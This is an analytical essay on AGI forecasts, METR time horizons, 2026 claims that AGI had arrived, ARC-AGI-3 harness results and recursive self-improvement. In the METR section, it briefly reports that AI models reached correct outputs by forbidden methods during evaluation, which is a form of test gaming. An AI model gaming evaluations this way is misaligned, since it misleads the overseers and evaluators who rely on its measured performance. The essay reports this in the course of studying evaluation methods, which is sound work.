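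The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, alongside "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. For FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel considered a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Clerk costs twice as much as human labour, so it meets the cost condition, but it fails on quality. The bar is high because a system that fell short in even one occupation would not qualify. A footnote in the same publication describes the bar differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical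 tasks.

The AI Impacts surveys ask about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, while full automation of labour arrives when someone could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both include physical work and concern feasibility, not adoption.

| Question | Physical work | Cost limit | Latest median | When and whom |
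|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | None | August 2028 | July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes | None | October 2032 | July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters |
| FRI panel, AGI | No | Five times human cost | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Yes | Below human cost | 2042 | December 2024, 1,580 researchers across the survey |
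| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Yes | Below human cost | 2098 | The same survey |

The Metaculus dates come from the site's own list of AGI questions. The median for the harder question was June 2033 in October 2025, and Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of such pages, recorded a median of September 2032 in March 2026. Manifold, a rival site, copied the question word for word in *When will the first general AI system be devised* and shows a later expected year, 2036. However, that figure is an average, which a few very late guesses pull up more than they would a median.

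FRI's dates are also less comparable with the others than they look. The panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and 2050 is the median only for the case in which it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. To reach an overall chance of 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. The panel's conditional forecast passes 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so the date falls about halfway between, around 2057. (This is approximate, because medians from different answers don't combine exactly.)

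FRI asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises this kind of wording because a forecast of what panellists will say is not a forecast of how likely the event is. A panellist might expect AGI in 2040 but expect colleagues not to acknowledge it until 2045.

### How much comes from the bar, and how much from beliefs about progress?

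The two AI Impacts questions offer the cleanest comparison, because the same kind of respondent answered both in the same survey. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a response rate of 10 per cent and notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. That may bias both dates, but it doesn't explain the 56-year gap between them. The 2023 round also produced a large gap, with medians of 2047 and 2116.

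A difference in difficulty can't explain the gap either. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI, yet the surveyed researchers put it more than half a century later. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks that the definitions and the way of asking contribute. Perhaps "task" suggests something short and self-contained, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon's entire job. Whatever the cause, the 56-year gap shows how strongly people react to a description, and is weak evidence of how long AI would take to get from HLMI to full automation.

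Anyone who quotes only the HLMI date therefore gives the answer that makes AI researchers sound most confident. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions with equal weight. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103. The pooled forecast is a fairer account of what the researchers believed than the HLMI date alone.

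Forecasts also differ widely because people hold different beliefs about progress. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25 per cent chance of meeting the harder Metaculus definition by 2048. In October 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave the same chance of meeting it by October 2028, twenty years sooner. The wording was the same, so the difference comes from who was forecasting and from the three years in between, which included the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually keen on AI. The HLMI date also moved earlier within one series of surveys, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

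The experts and superforecasters on FRI's panel differ by only three years, but both groups are very uncertain. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI's paper on the project, attributes roughly half of the spread in its forecasts to each person's uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts.

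These figures don't divide neatly, and stricter definitions don't always get later dates. HLMI is stricter than FRI's AGI on almost every count, since it includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its median is eight years earlier. Who answers and how the question sounds to them evidently matter more here than what the definition literally requires.

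Forecasts are earlier still when the definition is vaguer. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed by this definition, and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. The sample is small, and the researchers answered a month after OpenAI's talk of AGI, so the wording is only one possible reason for the high figures.

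### METR's time horizons

Some forecasters prefer to extend a measured trend. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's chance of success against task length. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

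METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, on which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the measured trend steeper. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time is 89 days. The measured speed of progress therefore depends on the choice of tasks and starting year.

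How reliable the model has to be matters at least as much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. For its predecessor, Opus 4.5, the figures were 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. An employer who can't check every result would care more about the 80% horizon, and even an 80% success rate would be poor for work such as payroll.

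The test is too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.6, whose 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, and METR could say only that the horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

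A second problem is cheating, which longer tasks would not fix. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected cheating and how it treated the runs where it found some. A run that reaches the right output by a forbidden method could count as a success, as a failure or not at all, and each choice gives a different horizon. METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. As of 6 October, according to Metavert, METR had logged no update to its tracker since 8 May, so the trend line does not cover the systems behind the September claims.

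### Extending the line to a month of work

Suppose, even so, that the trend continues. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12), so going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings. That would take about 338 days at 89 days per doubling, or about 498 days at 131 days per doubling, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

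| Success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 7.2 | November 2027 | September 2028 |

The second row assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, but it did not between the two Opus models. The starting point is also uncertain. For half the tasks, the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 and the slower doubling rate give November 2027, while the top of the interval and the faster rate give June 2026, which has already passed.

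FRI's panel does not expect the trend to continue. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that some model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 2026. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would reach eight hours about six months later. The experts must therefore have expected a sharp slowdown or given the trend little weight.

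A model that could do month-long software tasks would not meet any of the definitions above. The FRI definition covers every non-physical occupation, not just programming. HLMI and the harder Metaculus question also require physical skill, and the easier Metaculus question includes a Turing test and a video game. "Levels of AGI" comes nearest, but it ranks a system against skilled people on most cognitive tasks. A time horizon doesn't provide that ranking, because it measures only how long a task takes a person, and a competent programmer and a brilliant one might both finish a month-long project with very different results.

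The trend is better evidence for a milestone confined to programming. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's measurements to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group moved its predicted dates slightly earlier. Such a system could bring AGI nearer by speeding up AI research, but its arrival would be a separate event from AGI's.

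### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI systems' test scores. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found the same pattern in the panel's answers from late 2025, when the median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The actual score was 53 per cent by the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

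Todd, a member of the panel, scored everyone's predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. By September 2026 it had solved 94 per cent. One of his explanations is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he predicted a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

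Researchers' forecasts were less accurate for original mathematics. The median respondent in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 thought that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that full validation could take years. Even if the proof fails, AI has solved many lesser open problems since the survey, which few respondents seem to have expected so soon.

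Still, several well-known industry predictions did not come true by their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and it marks four of those as missed.

- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 per cent of code in 2025.
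- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, an academic pioneer of the field who also worked at Google, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by about 2021.

The site is anonymous, judges the predictions itself, and picks attention-grabbing ones, which are more likely to fail than others. Its verdict on Altman also depends on what "join the workforce" means. Todd is more generous to company leaders, and thinks that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

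The two records are more consistent than they seem, because forecasters underestimated how fast scores on fixed tests would rise, while most of the missed industry dates concern whole jobs or human ability in general. Revenue is an exception, because it has grown faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But Todd also reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or output by now, and they were right. A definition such as FRI's depends on performance across whole occupations, so the surprises in mathematics are a reason to move its date earlier, though probably by less than their size suggests.

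Readers can't learn from an AGI forecast that doesn't say what would count as AGI. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions every autumn and grades them a year later. It counts a prediction as right only if every condition in it is met, and it graded two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of its nine predictions in October 2026 is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction comes with no definition, so there is no condition to grade. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey would already mark it correct, while FRI's median expert gives AGI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039.

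## Has AGI already arrived?

Several people who build AI or sell chips for it announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived. Most of them named no test that others could use to check the claim.

### The announcements

In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether an AI that could launch, grow and run a billion-dollar company by itself would count as AGI. "I think we have achieved AGI," Huang replied, as NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* recounts. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he had in mind an agent whose app is briefly popular and worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds that 100,000 such agents would build another Nvidia at 0%. In 2023 he had used a different standard, software that does reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence. He expected AI to meet that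 standard within five years, HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* notes.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there", meaning that AI would soon handle almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer, though still unevenly. On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

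Three days after the launch, Huang posted that "AGI has arrived" and that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, with many more processors on the way. Shortly before, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had said that AGI doesn't matter. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence in September. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said "Okay, fine, we built AGIs". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes his more recent remark that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term".

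By November some of the claims were about superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk identified no model and offered no specific evidence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote a little more cautiously the same day that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). A correct proof would be a historic result, but it would be evidence about mathematics alone, and superintelligence means far exceeding the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain.

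### The case that current systems qualify

The most developed academic argument appeared in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), whose fields are philosophy, computer science and linguistics, conclude that "by reasonable standards" the answer is yes. They assume that people have general intelligence and ask how anyone recognises it in another person. Nobody uses a single decisive test. People accept increasingly strong evidence, which Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises as three levels:

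- At the Turing-test level, a system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that the third is not required because hardly any person reaches it. They cite a Turing test in March 2025 in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. They also cite models that have helped mathematicians prove theorems and proposed scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed. Some critics find a new missing ability after each success, which Chen and colleagues call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual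 scepticism".

The argument is appealing mainly because it applies the same standard to machines and people. But *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An ordinary teenager has general intelligence but could not do most paid work, so Chen and colleagues may be right about general intelligence even if no system yet meets the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI.

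Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the arrival even earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn grammar and a great deal about the world, so mastering language gives it a much broader ability. In humans, language is more separate from other abilities, since people who lose their speech through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in a model. His argument is about breadth, so it supports only Emerging AGI in the grid by Morris and colleagues.

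### The case against

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered the Nature comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that people have weakened the term by treating benchmark scores as evidence of it. They also argue that right answers can come from the wrong process. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

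This is a good reason to test systems on incomplete evidence, but it does not show that behaviour is the wrong thing to measure, because the experimenters found the difference by observing behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard, but that definition counts only the rewards an agent collects, not how it collects them. Their point about reliability is stronger, since a system that fails when conditions change slightly would collect less reward across a wide range of environments. Some of their evidence is old, though, including 2023 estimates of how much human work AI could do, and all of it predates Astra.

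In August, when OpenAI was still testing Astra internally, Marcus accused the model's admirers in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* of the fallacy of composition, by inferring from success at some mathematics that a system is good at everything. He thinks mathematics is a special case because software can check a proof and developers can generate any number of examples whose answers they know to be correct. Neither is possible for a military strategy. After the launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was, by several accounts, a genuine advance. He was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has promoted for years. He thinks the key question is how robust that ability is outside the test.

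Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, applies a much stricter standard. He told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched *all* human cognitive capabilities, and was sure people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which it fails. He is probably right, but a definition that requires only "most" tasks allows for such failures. Brockman himself expected AGI to be jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others.

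Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk in November that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, he wrote, while developers have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training. Many definitions of AGI exclude physical work, so the lack of such robots doesn't rule out AGI under those definitions. But his comparison of training hours matters for definitions based on efficient learning, such as Chollet's. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate* (2026) collected several replies, including one that the teenager had already trained for 17 years. Chollet's formula would count that experience too, so the gap is smaller than LeCun's figures suggest, though probably still large.

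Investors do not seem to expect an economic upheaval either. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that explosive growth should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates before it arrives. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and firms have more reason to borrow. Interest rates are evidence of AI's expected effects more than its ability, since very capable AI could still spread too slowly to raise them.

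### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the September dispute was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that succeeded Chollet's grid puzzles. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games. In the spring Chollet said that even the best models scored below 1 per cent, and that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

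ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two results for Astra on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both used the same model, but with different harnesses.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between requests | Notes it chooses to write | Its hidden reasoning, plus a compressed version of long conversations |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
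| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the adapter, Astra did better with its reasoning effort set to "none" than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Much of the difficulty there therefore seems to come from having to rebuild a train of thought from notes. OpenAI similarly reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled the results of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

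Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still eight times as high.

Which score is better depends on what one wants to compare. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for ranking models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players remembered their reasoning between moves. It also uses documented features that any developer can call, so customers could assemble the system that scored 99.9 per cent. But The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took a rival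 model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. If a near-perfect score made a system AGI, Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness would also qualify.

In early 2026 some people claimed that models already had the raw intelligence for AGI and lacked only the software around them. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, replied that some of the gaps looked like gaps in raw skill, and that AGI did not exist yet if the software it needed had not been built. The adapter result shows that developers have now built that software for these games, but nobody has shown that the same software would enable a model to do a year's work in an accounts department.

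Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra in the adapter used fewer actions than the median for people who finished the level. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

The foundation still does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and they cover a small part of what people learn. Although failing them was good evidence that a system could not learn like a person, succeeding at them does not show that it can learn a trade. The foundation had already said when it released the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

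### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for AGI researchers, tried to judge the claims by tests that others had proposed. It says that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that several of the proposed abilities have not been directly evaluated on Astra. The table below sorts the main tests by the kind of evidence available. "Not tested" means that nobody appears to have published a result for Astra.

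| Test | What it asks of the system | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Measured by ARC Prize: 62.7% or 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics | Measured, as reported by OpenAI: 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | Measured, as reported by OpenAI: 72.6% |
| Turing's Imitation Game | Pass for a person in conversation | Inferred from earlier GPT models |
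| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain from its design | Inferred from earlier GPT models |
| METR's time horizon | Complete long tasks unaided | Not tested as of early October |
| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to automatically generated environments | Not tested |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve any problem set with the objects in a room | Not tested |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Not tested |
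| Robot Student Test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | Not tested |
| Nilsson's Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Not tested |

Results inferred from older models are less certain than they look, because a new model does not always keep its predecessor's abilities. The Next Web reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra better than Sol on long office projects and less likely to invent facts, but worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Astra would probably still pass a Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed, but no one has yet run one on it.

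OpenAI's own figures also warrant some caution. Archived copies of its launch page show that five results changed after publication. The reported share of answers in which Astra invented facts went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent, then back to 4.2. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The result is evidence about OpenAI's research, but it can't be used to show that Astra is AGI.

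### The ten tasks

When Huang said that AGI had arrived, Marcus answered with a list of tasks from a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agree that success at eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it fails. They sort the tasks by the kind of person who could do them.

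- Ordinary adults could follow a new film and explain its plot twists, answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts could write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
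- Only the most accomplished people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, make a Nobel-calibre discovery, or translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

One program does not have to do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide, and may credit AI with a task that nobody has tried if it is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

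The panel has not ruled on any task. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside review, said at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps manage the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the ten tasks. On Astra's launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them, and in August he had said that even five would surprise him. The newer evidence is strongest for two tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can learn unfamiliar games, though those games are simpler than most commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the translation task, but passing that task requires handling 20 out of 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics.

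Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is based on a well-educated adult, and then answered Huang with tasks that partly describe superintelligence. The bet's scoring supports this complaint. Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so a system that did everything else would score seven and lose. As Marcus and Brundage say, success would be strong evidence of AGI. But nearly everyone alive would fail, so a system's failure would be weak evidence that it isn't AGI.

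### One system, six definitions

A claim that AGI has arrived is much easier to check when it comes with a definition. In November Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that equals most human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on a computer, and concludes that the model is "almost" there. The model wrote a research paper with a clever design, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper was 182 pages long and not publishable.

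He also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a newsletter for equipment salespeople. Mollick found the plan plausible, but he stopped at a demonstration because he worried that the business would charge customers and deliver nothing of quality. The model estimated a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success. This is probably the closest thing to a test of Huang's March standard, though its target was a tiny fraction of a billion dollars.

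The verdicts below concern Astra alone. The one positive verdict depends on evidence from earlier models.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: the first two levels of evidence for general intelligence | Probably met | They judged that earlier models had reached both levels; Astra's mathematics results point the same way |
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | Human-level efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapter; most other skills not tested |
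| OpenAI Charter: highly autonomous and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench; physical work not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 points across ten abilities | Not tested | GPT-5 scored 57; no published total for Astra |
| "Levels of AGI": Competent, at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Not tested | No agreed list of tasks; the published ratings date from 2023 |
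| Huang, March 2026: an agent that briefly builds a billion-dollar business | Not tested | Mollick's small trial used a different model and stopped before launch |

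## Is AGI a point that is crossed or a range that is passed through?

A verdict on whether Astra is AGI matters most if something changes at the line. People who think that something does may have any of three claims in mind:

- Ability jumps. Systems improve gradually until they suddenly gain most of the human abilities they lacked.
- Effects jump. Ability rises smoothly, but beyond some level its consequences grow abruptly.
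- A date is useful. Nothing jumps, but governments and companies plan better around an agreed line. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody matures overnight.

Measurements so far give little evidence of a jump in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECI scores rise almost in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Its figures imply about 15 extra points for each tenfold increase in compute. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but over a series of models rather than in one leap. An index that averages many tests can still hide jumps in single skills, such as Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness was changed.

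### Why a small gain in reliability can look like a jump

Suppose a job has 20 steps and a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and nobody can correct them, the system completes the job correctly 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent per step it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. With an improvement of less than five percentage points per step, a product that few firms would buy becomes one that many could rely on.

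The compounding of errors over many steps is the simplest reason to expect effects to jump while ability rises smoothly. But assuming that errors are never corrected and occur independently exaggerates the jump. If a system that is 95 per cent reliable per step catches and fixes half its mistakes, it performs as if it were 97.5 per cent reliable, which raises its success rate on the 20-step job from 36 to 60 per cent. Errors also tend to cluster, because a system that misreads its instructions goes wrong at many steps of one job while other jobs are unaffected.

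An economy also contains many jobs, and they do not all become feasible at the same time. The table extends the calculation to shorter and longer jobs.

| Steps in the job | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0% | 1% | 61% |
| Average of the four | 28% | 54% | 87% |

The average rises more evenly than the success rate for most individual jobs. If every employer wanted nine jobs in ten done correctly, the error rate per step could be no higher than about 2 per cent for the five-step job and about 0.02 per cent for the 500-step job. Going from the first rate to the second means a hundredfold fall, which takes between six and seven years if the error rate halves every year, but just over two years if it halves every four months. Even the shorter period is a range, but a labour ministry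 might experience it as a point.

The transition would also be less smooth if the same missing ability kept AI systems out of many jobs. If the inability to learn from experience were the main obstacle in most occupations, a system that could learn this way could enter many of them at once.

### When AI does AI research

AI research is a special case because progress there improves AI's performance in other work. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

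This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for very different things. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), written by two of the paper's authors, explains that some apply it to any contribution AI makes to its own development, and others only to development without people. The paper instead examines "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

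Imagine a company with a fixed stock of chips, where AI systems do all the research. Software efficiency is how much research the company gets out of a given amount of computing. The company has done 100 units of research so far, and it takes a year to reach 200. Suppose doubling the total quadruples software efficiency. The next doubling, from 200 to 400, requires twice as much new research, but the research proceeds four times as fast, so it takes six months. If efficiency had risen by a factor of only 1.4, the next doubling would have taken about 17 months.

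Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research input more than doubles software efficiency.

| Gain in efficiency per doubling of research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.4 times | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 35 months |

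Real companies still depend on human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

- the growth in software efficiency for a given growth in research effort
- the growth in research effort for a given growth in AI capability
- the growth in AI capability for a given growth in software efficiency.

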